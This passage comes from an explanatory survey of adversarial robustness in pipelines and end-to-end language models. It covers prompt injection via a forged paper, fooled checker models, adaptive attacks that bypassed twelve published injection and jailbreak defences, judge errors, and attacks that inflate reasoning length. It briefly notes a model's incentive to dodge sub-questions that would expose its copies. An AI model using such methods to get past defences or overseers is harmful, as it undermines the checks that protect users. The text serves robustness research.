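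Still, voting does not require complete independence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes limit what voting can achieve only if they sometimes push the voters' accuracy below one half. Otherwise, correlation only increases the number of voters needed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a guarantee that does not require independence. If more than half of the models keep the same verdict under every permitted change to an input, the majority vote keeps it too. The same work notes that committees have made model judges more resistant to prompt injection.

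Voting can succeed even when most of the voters are wrong, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out, because scattered wrong answers may each get fewer votes than the right one. An attacker who steers every fooled model towards the same wrong answer removes this advantage. The advantage may be small even without an attacker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

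These correlations all come from ordinary mistakes, and mistakes caused by attacks could be more or less correlated. A prompt tuned to one model's quirks might not affect the others, while a well-forged medical paper would probably mislead them all.

### What a fragment leaves out

Suppose the forged paper reports a large benefit and the other nine report none. A reader of all ten would notice the disagreement and might check the forged paper more closely, but a call that reads only that paper has nothing to compare it with. Splitting the paper into sections also hides contradictions within it. If the methods section mentions 40 participants and the results table adds up to 400, a reader of the whole paper can spot the contradiction, but two calls that each read one section cannot.

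Tian and colleagues illustrate a related loss with a simulation based on cell biology. One program selected the most informative genes from a large dataset, and a second program used only those genes to classify cells in a smaller dataset. When the second program used all 1,000 genes instead, it scored 0.380 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Selection raised the score to 0.461 when the first program had clean data, but lowered it to 0.330 when the researchers weakened the signal in that data and added noise. Dividing the work hurt when the first stage was unreliable because the second stage could not recover genes that the first had discarded.

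This comparison favours the undivided program because none of the data it used was corrupted. A fair test would have attacked both programs. The programs were also small statistical models, and the corruption was random noise, not chosen to mislead them.

In a pipeline, a later step can restore some of the missing context. The call that combines the ten reports can detect that one disagrees with the other nine. If the fourth report contains only "randomised trial, benefit found", a forgery looks the same as an honest outlier. If it also gives the number of participants, the size of the effect and the trial's registration number, the system can check whether the figures are plausible and whether the trial exists. But a longer report also has more room for the attacker's text.

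An end-to-end model has all the context from the start, but may not use it. It also reads any instruction hidden in the fourth paper with everything else, so the instruction can affect how the model treats the nine honest papers.

### Helpers that an attacker can fool

A process-based system often relies on another model to evaluate its steps. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argued that such helper models are a weak point in most plans for making advanced AI safe. Its researchers knew of no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack, so they expected helper models to be vulnerable too.

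FAR.AI mainly considered attacks by the system being trained, and described its risk ratings as subjective. Training on a helper's scores also rewards outputs that the helper mistakenly scores highly, so FAR.AI rated training against a learned reward model as high risk and imitation of human demonstrations as low to medium. It rated a version of Iterated Amplification that relies on imitation as medium. A model that sends sub-questions to copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, but it is also unusually well placed to find them. One bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree of questions.

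FAR.AI's experimental evidence came from the game of Go. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. FAR.AI compared this search to amplification, because both use extra computation to improve on a model's first response. Its first attack won 99% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. A later attack exploited a deeper weakness that search did not remove. It still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for KataGo to play well beyond human level.

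FAR.AI's answer was to design systems that can tolerate a compromised helper. Developers can give each model only the access it needs, stop the main system from querying its checkers, and use several checkers that work in different ways, so that a warning from one uncompromised checker is enough to reveal a problem. The Go attack provides some support for using different checkers, because it won only about 3% of games against two other programs that it had not trained against. However, a Go player on the team adapted the strategy after a few games and then frequently beat one of those programs, so differences between checkers may not protect a system for long against an attacker who can experiment.

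How much an attacker gains by fooling a checker also depends on what the checker is allowed to do. If it can only reject outputs, tricking it into approving a bad one leaves the system about as exposed as it would be without a checker, but if it chooses the output or supplies the training signal, the attacker can steer the result. FAR.AI's pessimism applies just as much to end-to-end models, since they are learned systems too.

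A process-based system may not stay process-based, even if it is well defended. Commenting on Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov argued that the people maintaining such a system would be under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its results, and asked why they would want the proposed evaluator, which rejects less understandable designs. If they gave in to that pressure, the system would keep its interfaces, and any openings they give an attacker, but lose the clear roles that help a defender notice tampering.

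History mostly supports Vendrov's view. Ought itself acknowledged that research on vision and language had started with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end ones. Since then, training on outcomes has produced much of the skill of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

Vendrov thought modular systems could still win because developers can reuse their parts. A company building a robot arm could train one network to turn images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other products. Reuse would keep the parts separate, but an attack on a widely used part might work against every product that contains it.

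Another commenter replied that a system trained only for results might misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which should worry its maintainers even if they care only about their own product. An attacker's input is an extreme example of such conditions, so frequent attacks could give maintainers a commercial reason to keep the steps understandable.

### One, most or all

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many steps an attack has to defeat. If $n$ steps fail independently with probability $q$, the chance that at least $m$ of them fail is

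$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ failures}) = \sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

The case for decomposition corresponds to $m = n$ and the case against it to $m = 1$, with majority voting in between. The value of $m$ depends on both the system's design and what the attacker wants.

Suppose the iron-supplement pipeline has three calls read each paper, and each report records a finding only if at least two calls agree on it. If any call returns something the system can't process, the whole pipeline stops. The attacker controls the fourth paper and has a 2% chance of defeating any given call.

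| What the attacker wants | What has to fail | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all calls share one weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer "yes" | Every stage: the vote of the three readers, the removal of weak studies, and the combining call | 0.00005% | 2% |
| A false finding in the report on the fourth paper | Most of the readers: at least two of the three | 0.12% | 2% |
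| No answer at all | Any one of the three readers | 5.9% | 2% |

If failures are independent, an attacker is more than 100,000 times as likely to achieve the easiest of these goals as the hardest. The difference disappears when weaknesses are fully shared, which is consistent with Li and Hai's theorem that every voting threshold behaves like a single voter as correlation approaches one.

If failures are independent, the two extra readers make a false report much less likely but nearly triple the chance that the attacker can stop the pipeline.

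## The case that robustness has not been measured well enough to compare

Suppose a tester runs the same attack on the iron-supplement pipeline and an end-to-end model, and it succeeds on 5% of questions with the pipeline and 40% with the model. The pipeline may be harder to attack, or the attack may be poorly suited to pipelines, and someone who had studied this pipeline first could have reached 40% as well. Sceptics think most published robustness figures leave both explanations open, and so can't settle whether decomposition helps or hurts.

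An attack that works proves a weakness, but one that fails proves very little. Let $S$ be the success rate of the best attack that the threat model allows, and $\hat{S}$ the rate that a tester actually reached. The best attack does at least as well as any other, so

$$\hat{S} \le S.$$

Showing that the pipeline is more robust means showing that $S_{\text{pipeline}} < S_{\text{model}}$. This takes a lower bound on $S_{\text{model}}$, which any good attack on the model supplies, and an upper bound on $S_{\text{pipeline}}$, which no attack supplies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that a mathematical proof of robustness could supply the upper bound, but that such proofs scale badly and are especially hard to obtain for language models. In practice, testers have to attack the pipeline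 as hard as they can and fail. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on how strong the attack was on whichever system looks more robust.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned from image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture, that high accuracy on unaltered pictures is no evidence of robustness. An attacker alters the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network gives the wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce even a network that outperforms people to random guessing.

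With white-box access, the attacker can compute the *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the network's error. If $L$ measures that error, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $y$ is the correct label, the standard attack repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of each step, and Proj moves the result back to within the permitted distance of the original image. The attack takes little compute and nearly always breaks an undefended network.

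A designer can stop this attack by making the gradient useless, without removing the weaknesses it would have found. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran the step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing five of the seven to 5% accuracy or less. This stronger testing could also identify a defence that helped. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks generated during training, did not rely on the effect and kept 47% accuracy.

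By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by their own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. An attacker often needed to defeat only one or two components of a complicated defence.

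Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each needs careful tuning to a particular defence. This makes it hard to compare a pipeline fairly with an end-to-end model. If an attack developed on single models is run unchanged on both, it is adaptive for the end-to-end model but not for the pipeline.

### Why text is harder to attack automatically

The image methods do not carry over directly to text because an attacker cannot change a token such as "aspirin" slightly, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. The gradient may point to a spot between tokens where there is no word, so the attacker has to try whole substitutions and test their effect.

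The best-known method for doing this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the prompt and uses the gradient to estimate which substitutions would make the attacker's desired reply more likely. It then tries a batch of them on the model, keeps the best, and repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ such strings, so even this search covers almost none of them. The strings it finds also tend to be gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text can catch.

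The other difficulty is deciding which changes to allow. Image researchers agreed on limits such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. No similar limit works for text, because the size of an edit doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Deleting "no" from "no clear benefit" reverses the finding, whereas a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. When the attacker only wants a harmful reply, the prompt doesn't have to resemble an original, so most researchers set no limit.

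Without a limit, testers lose a way to check whether their attacks are faulty. An attacker who can change an image without restriction can replace it with a different one, so Athalye and colleagues treated any success rate below 100% in that setting as a sign of a faulty attack. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not work for language models, because even unrestricted automated attacks often fail on models that people can break by hand.

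They say the field has progressed slowly partly because researchers have focused on improving benchmark numbers and breaking the newest commercial models, and have given too little attention to whether others could reproduce or compare the results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, independently reached similar conclusions. They first circulated their paper as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for a 2026 conference. In their view, most of the small, precisely defined image problems remained unsolved after a decade of work, and language models have made the problems harder to define as well.

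### How a pipeline can look robust without being so

A pipeline blocks gradients wherever one call passes text to the next. When the forged paper changes slightly, the probabilities that the call reading it assigns to each word of its report shift smoothly, but the words it chooses stay the same until one flips. A tester therefore can't follow a gradient from the final answer back to the paper. If the calls choose their words partly at random, the same paper can also produce different reports. Athalye and colleagues list repeated network computations, each taking the last one's output as its input, among the causes of useless gradients. These obstacles don't make the forged paper any less convincing to the call that reads it.

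A tester can get around this problem by attacking the reading call alone, where gradients are available, and searching for a paper that makes it report a large randomised trial with a clear benefit. The tester then runs the whole pipeline to see whether that report changes the answer. This follows the advice of Tramèr and colleagues to find the component that matters and target it. The tester can also use a search that needs only the system's outputs. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers attacking multi-step systems often can't see the intermediate outputs, which makes it hard to improve an attack, but a tester who built the pipeline can record those outputs.

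Reasoning models have a milder form of the same problem, since they choose thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. An attacker can compute a gradient directly from the answer back to the input only in a direct-answer model. A comparison that relies on GCG will therefore tend to make every other kind of system look more robust than it is.

The defence SmoothLLM shows how hard it can be to interpret a negative result. It sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to a model and combines the replies, so GCG can't attack it directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a substitute attack designed for SmoothLLM, but it was no stronger than attacks prepared for the undefended model. This may mean that the defence is strong, or that the substitute was weak, since an attacker who knows about a defence should normally do better than one who doesn't.

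### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence that the image-classifier history is repeating itself. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts users write to get a model to produce what it should refuse. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed collection of known attacks or an automated search that used little compute.

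Each of the new attacks was a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them against the defended system, and using the promising ones to propose better ones. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm, or people. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited the scoring.

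| What the defence adds | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

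Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

MELON is the closest of the twelve defences to a decomposed check. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs take the same action, the instruction for that action probably came from the document, not the user. To get past this check, an attack has to work in the normal run and stay inactive in the other. The search managed this 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When it had full details of the defence, it quickly found instructions that applied only in the normal run, and success rose to 95%. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

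More than 500 people in a public competition did better still. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. One participant's success was enough to count for the whole group, so people and the search had very different attack budgets. But a tester relying on the search alone would have wrongly recorded robustness in the remaining 31% of cases.

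These results discredit many low figures, but they do not show whether pipelines or end-to-end models are harder to attack. The defences protected different models on different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers. They also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computation, because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much work it took to break. The amount of work matters a great deal when comparing pipelines with end-to-end models, because even if a determined attacker eventually breaks both, the one that takes a hundred times as much work is still harder to attack.

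Schwinn and colleagues had expected outsiders to run fewer such re-tests, because attacks on language models cost so much. The team behind this re-test included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its work doesn't show that an ordinary university group could do the same.

Some researchers object that newer models are plainly harder to attack, so the field must be making progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist the average attack better, but they see much less improvement in the worst case, which is what matters if a single successful attack can do serious harm.

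Even the ranking of two systems can depend on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for several attacks on the same six models. The Adaptive attack succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, while GPTFuzzer succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Two testers who each used only one of these attacks, but not the same one, would have disagreed about which model was safer.

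A better-aimed attack can also change how robust a model appears. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into parts, such as the instruction, the examples and the required format, and altered one part at a time. On a set of programming tasks, their method scored 67% against GPT-4o, while the better of two earlier methods scored 31%. However, some of their alterations delete a whole part of the prompt. A model that fails after losing its instruction may not have been deceived, so the 67% probably includes some failures that occurred because the task became harder.

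### Judges that get it wrong

To measure how often attacks produce harmful replies, researchers usually use another language model, an automatic *judge*, to classify the replies. Any misclassification directly affects the attack success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human raters on replies from four openly available models. One judge had marked 6,642 replies as harmful, but the human raters agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the subject and the model that wrote the reply. On some subjects the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges did not solve the problem.

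The raters saw only replies that a judge had flagged, so this experiment can't show how many successful attacks judges miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) examined that error, starting from 596 replies that people had already labelled. Putting harmless text around a harmful reply changed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges 57% to 100% of the time. Putting a single sentence of refusal in front changed them 39% to 88% of the time. Two people examined 80 of the replies that had escaped detection in this way and found that all of them still contained the harmful content.

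Gao recommends that researchers report a judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, and its *recall*, the share of harmful replies that it flags. With one reply per test item, the two give a corrected rate:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{true}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a judge labels 40% of replies from both a pipeline and an end-to-end model as successful attacks, with perfect recall on each. If its precision is 50% on the pipeline's replies and 90% on the model's, the true rates are 20% and 36%. Precision could plausibly differ this much, because a pipeline's last call might write short, uniform reports while a reasoning model writes long explanations. The judge's instructions matter too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which changing the prompt template shifted a judge's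 own resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points.

False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate more when the attack makes repeated attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends many slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in the tests described in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 100 harmless replies will be counted as successful 63% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

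### Attack budgets and random answers

Genuine successes add up in the same way, so a 2% chance per try becomes 87% over 100 independent tries. A report that gives only the 2% figure describes an attacker who gives up after one attempt. (To check that the tries really are independent, a tester has to repeat attempts on each question.)

Even a perfect score can be misleading. If 100 independent attack attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. But if the chance were 3%, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

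Attackers can also read a defender's replies and change their approach. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model does this over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a single-turn test would make almost any of these defenders look secure.

The comparison also depends on whether the attack budget is measured in model calls or in attempts. The iron-supplement pipeline makes 13 calls for each answer, so a budget of 1,300 calls per question allows 100 attempts on the pipeline and 1,300 on a single model. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on the pipeline and 0.2% of the time on the single model. Then 87% of attackers would break the pipeline and 93% would break the single model, so the pipeline would look slightly more robust even though each attempt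 on it is ten times as likely to work. Counting calls makes sense for an attacker who practises on a private copy and pays for the computation, but counting attempts is better for one who submits forged papers to a public service.

When a system's answers vary randomly between runs, it can appear vulnerable to an attack that has no effect. Suppose a system answers an unaltered question correctly 98% of the time. Over 100 runs, it has an 87% chance of giving at least one wrong answer, so repeating the question would usually look like a successful attack. To separate an attack's effect from chance, the tester has to run the unaltered question just as many times as the altered one.

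### Hosted models that change

Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, and developers can update them without notice. Schwinn and colleagues describe commercial models that early GCG attacks could break but that resisted the same attacks after an update. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter. If a tester attacks a pipeline in March and an end-to-end model in June, both built on the same hosted model, any difference between them might come from an update in April.

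Filters also make it unclear what the tester is comparing. A hosted "model" may be a system that screens the input, generates a reply and screens that too. A tester who treats such a system as an end-to-end model and compares it with a process-based system is comparing two pipelines, one of which has undisclosed steps. Rando and colleagues object that these filters prevent rigorous adaptive tests, though they accept that the filters protect users.

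Openly available models avoid both problems because the tester can keep a fixed copy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only such models, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could also offer researchers fixed versions of hosted models for a guaranteed period. Without an arrangement like this, results on the models people actually use will remain hard to repeat.

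### What checkable answers solve

Some of these difficulties come from asking whether a reply is harmful, and disappear when a program can check the answer. If the ten papers support "no clear benefit" and the system must choose between yes, no and unclear, a program can mark "yes" as wrong without a judge. Testers can check the success of some prompt injections just as directly, for example by looking at whether a system sent an email that an injected instruction told it to send.

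| Problem | With a checkable answer |
|---|---|
| People disagree about what counts as success | Disappears for the final answer |
| The judge makes mistakes | Disappears if a program compares the answers, but returns if a model grades the intermediate steps |
| No distance shows whether two texts mean the same | Remains, because someone must confirm that the altered question still has the same correct answer |
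| Tokens are discrete and pipelines block gradients | Remains |
| Answers vary and budgets differ | Remains, but testers can run and score many more attempts |
| Hosted models change | Remains |

Some benchmark tasks are easier to check than others. Zheng and colleagues looked for the correct answer in replies to medical questions, counted a translation as broken if its overlap with a reference translation fell below a threshold, and had GPT-4o decide whether programs were correct. The success rates for these three kinds of task measure different things, even though all are given as percentages.

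A checkable goal can also help measure how well an attack searches. Schwinn and colleagues propose training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, so a search that fails to find it must be too weak. If testers put the same kind of secret into one call of a pipeline and into an end-to-end model, they could see how much of an apparent difference in robustness comes from the search.

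Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that simplified tests may miss the weaknesses that real attackers use. For example, people found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, a trick that automated attacks had missed. Another risk for pipelines is that the easiest tasks to check are also the easiest to decompose. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi has one right answer, which is why voting worked so well there. A pipeline that resists attack on such a task may do much worse when its steps require judgement, such as deciding how far to trust a medical paper.

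## Attacks through the question: does step-by-step reasoning help?

Much of the research on attacking reasoning models uses arithmetic, since a program can check the answers. In the basic setting, one model reasons by itself, and an attacker controls some or all of the input but can't edit the reasoning directly. Writing out steps might help the model notice a trick before it answers, but it might also make the model easier to attack, because an attacker can try to cut the reasoning short, prolong it or misdirect it.

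### More reasoning, fewer successful attacks

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a model becomes harder to attack when it reasons for longer. They varied the reasoning effort they requested from two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. They compared each model with itself, so its size, training and knowledge stayed the same.

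In the main test, a model received an addition, multiplication or competition problem and a marked block of text that it was instructed to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the block except the marker that closed it. The attacker tried to make the model give 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer.

One method, the *many-shot attack*, fills the block with examples of problems answered the way the attacker wants, and gets stronger with more examples. In another, a second language model wrote a text, received feedback on how it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times. The third used white-box access to replace words with *soft tokens*, vectors that need not correspond to any word. Zaremba and colleagues sampled the model's reasoning on training problems, adjusted the vectors to make the model more likely to produce that reasoning followed by the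 wrong answer, and then tested the vectors on new problems. An ordinary user couldn't run this attack, but it avoids the difficulty of searching through discrete words.

Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of a given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned more. The attacking language model also succeeded less often when the target model reasoned for longer. Even when the attack used soft tokens, more reasoning helped the target model resist it on nearly all the arithmetic tasks.

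The same happened when the researchers asked the model a factual question and gave it a web page containing both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. Planting more copies of the instructions made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning its success rate fell to zero in most settings.

More reasoning also helped against skilled human attackers, but less than it did on arithmetic, where attack success rates fell to near zero. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

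In the arithmetic results, the attack success rate counts only the attacker's chosen answer. When that answer was seven times the correct result, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then less often. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first did too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is unable to do what the attacker wants. Robust accuracy would show whether it still solved the problem.

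### Where extra reasoning did not help

On harmful requests, the attacking language model succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target model reasoned. It typically removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for general information on the same subject. The automatic grader counted many replies as successes even though they may not have broken OpenAI's rules, so Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes more to the grading than to the target model. They compare the target model to a judge and the rules to the law, since giving a judge more time doesn't close a loophole in the law.

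The same distinction applies to the ten medical papers. Longer reasoning may help a model follow a clear rule such as "ignore instructions inside the papers". But there is no equally clear rule for how far to trust a trial that looks genuine, so these results give less reason to expect longer reasoning to expose a forged finding.

Reasoning also gave limited protection against soft tokens. With enough of them and no restriction on their size, the attack succeeded nearly every time. When the researchers limited soft tokens to the size of ordinary word vectors, more reasoning helped, but an attack with enough soft tokens still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was fairly hard and the attacker's goal fairly easy.

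An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues combined a many-shot attack with a prompt that made the model reason less, which they called "Think Less". The combined attack was very effective on o1-mini and less so on o1-preview. A defender can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. The other attacks mostly left the reasoning the same length or made it longer, so they did not work simply by making the model reason less.

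At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on a typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping". However, the long reasoning may not have caused the wrong answers, since a confusing attack could cause both.

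The experiment provides good evidence that additional reasoning helps a model that can already use it resist attacks, provided the attacker can't reach the reasoning. A 2025 replication on open models examined that condition. The experiment provides no evidence about process supervision, because Zaremba and colleagues changed how long the models reasoned, not how they were trained.

### Making a model reason for too long

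Some attackers may not care whether the answer is right. A company that runs a reasoning model pays for every token, so an input that triples the length of the reasoning can cost the company money and slow the service for other users.

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, built such inputs by adding ten tokens to the end of a question. They had white-box access and used the GCG search, scoring each suffix on how well it made a very long sample solution more likely, encouraged words that tend to open a new line of reasoning, and discouraged the markers that end the reasoning or the answer. They tested the attack on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 50 questions from each of two sets of mathematics problems.

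| Model and problems | Reasoning tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama 8B, ORCA | 344 → 1,575 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen 7B, ORCA | 379 → 1,459 | 86% → 88% |

For the Llama model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the time per answer rose from 22 to 55 seconds and energy use nearly tripled. The same suffixes also lengthened the output of larger models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

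The attack left accuracy about the same or improved it. With 50 questions, a 2-point change is a single question, but the 22-point rise is probably real. That rise fits the finding that more reasoning tends to help, even when an attacker provoked it. A test that measured only robust accuracy would not detect the attack, and might score the attacked system higher.

An attacker can also hide the trigger in a document. Si and colleagues describe the attack in *OverThink* (2025) as planting a decoy problem in material that the model retrieves, so that the model spends effort on the decoy before it answers the user. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) describes a trigger that exploits the tendency of reasoning models to copy parts of the input into their reasoning. This trigger can change the length of the reasoning or its result.

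A direct-answer model has no reasoning to prolong, so written steps are only a weakness against this attack. In a pipeline, every call to a reasoning model could have the same weakness, although a designer can limit the length of each call. A process reward model might discourage pointless steps if it scored them low during training, but Si and colleagues did not test that.

### Irrelevant sentences

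CatAttack adds irrelevant remarks to a problem, originally to make models give wrong answers. Si and colleagues compared their own attack with one of these remarks, about how much cats sleep. The cat remark made the reasoning 16% to 45% longer but never lowered accuracy by more than 2 points in the runs where the model always chose the most likely next token.

That does not refute CatAttack's original finding that such remarks cause errors. With 50 questions per set, only a large effect would have been detectable, and a single fixed sentence is a weak version of the attack.

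Irrelevant remarks that contain numbers did more damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 true but irrelevant facts, such as the number of days in April, by placing them one at a time before mathematics problems in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still solved, on average, 86% of the GSM8K problems it had originally got right. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that also wrote out its reasoning, still solved 73%. Any number in an arithmetic problem could be relevant, and writing out the steps didn't reliably stop these models from using irrelevant ones.

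### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

Chen and colleagues' main interest was in *latent reasoning*, in which a model works through intermediate steps without putting them into words. At each step, the model produces an internal vector and feeds it back into itself:

$$h_i = f_\theta(x, h_{<i}).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_{<i}$ are the vectors so far and $h_i$ is the next one. The model writes its answer after about ten vectors. This is faster than writing hundreds of words, but people can't read the steps directly.

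Chen and colleagues' comparison included two latent models and their base models, which reasoned in words. CODI is based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and CoLaR is based on the small distilled DeepSeek model.

The attacker had white-box access and could put three or five tokens in front of each question. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attack searched for a prefix $s$ that maximised

$$P(w \mid s, x) - P(y \mid s, x),$$

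the probability of a chosen wrong answer $w$ minus that of the correct one. The table gives accuracy without the attack and with a five-token prefix. SVAMP and MultiArith are two further sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | In words | 40.7% → 25.3% | 58.0% → 37.0% | 61.0% → 42.7% |
| CODI (same base) | In vectors | 56.0% → 3.9% | 61.0% → 2.0% | 98.0% → 7.0% |
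| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | In words | 77.3% → 61.4% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 98.0% → 95.0% |
| CoLaR (same base) | In vectors | 27.3% → 0.2% | 47.0% → 0.0% | 88.0% → 1.0% |

On GSM8K, Llama kept 62% of its original accuracy and CODI only 7%, even though CODI started with higher accuracy. According to a separate model's check, almost none of the prefixes found for the latent models could have changed the correct answer.

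Some of this gap may come from the attack rather than the models. In a latent model, the attacker can follow a gradient from the answer back to the prefix, but written reasoning interrupts that gradient. Chen and colleagues describe how they computed gradients through the hidden steps, but describe no equivalent for written ones. Their search on the latent models also tried only 1,200 candidates (30 rounds of 40), whereas GCG typically uses 256,000 queries. That was enough to break the latent models, but a search that small could easily miss good attacks on models that write out their reasoning. On the distilled DeepSeek model, five-token prefixes did no better than three-token ones on GSM8K, which may mean the search wasn't making use of the two extra tokens.

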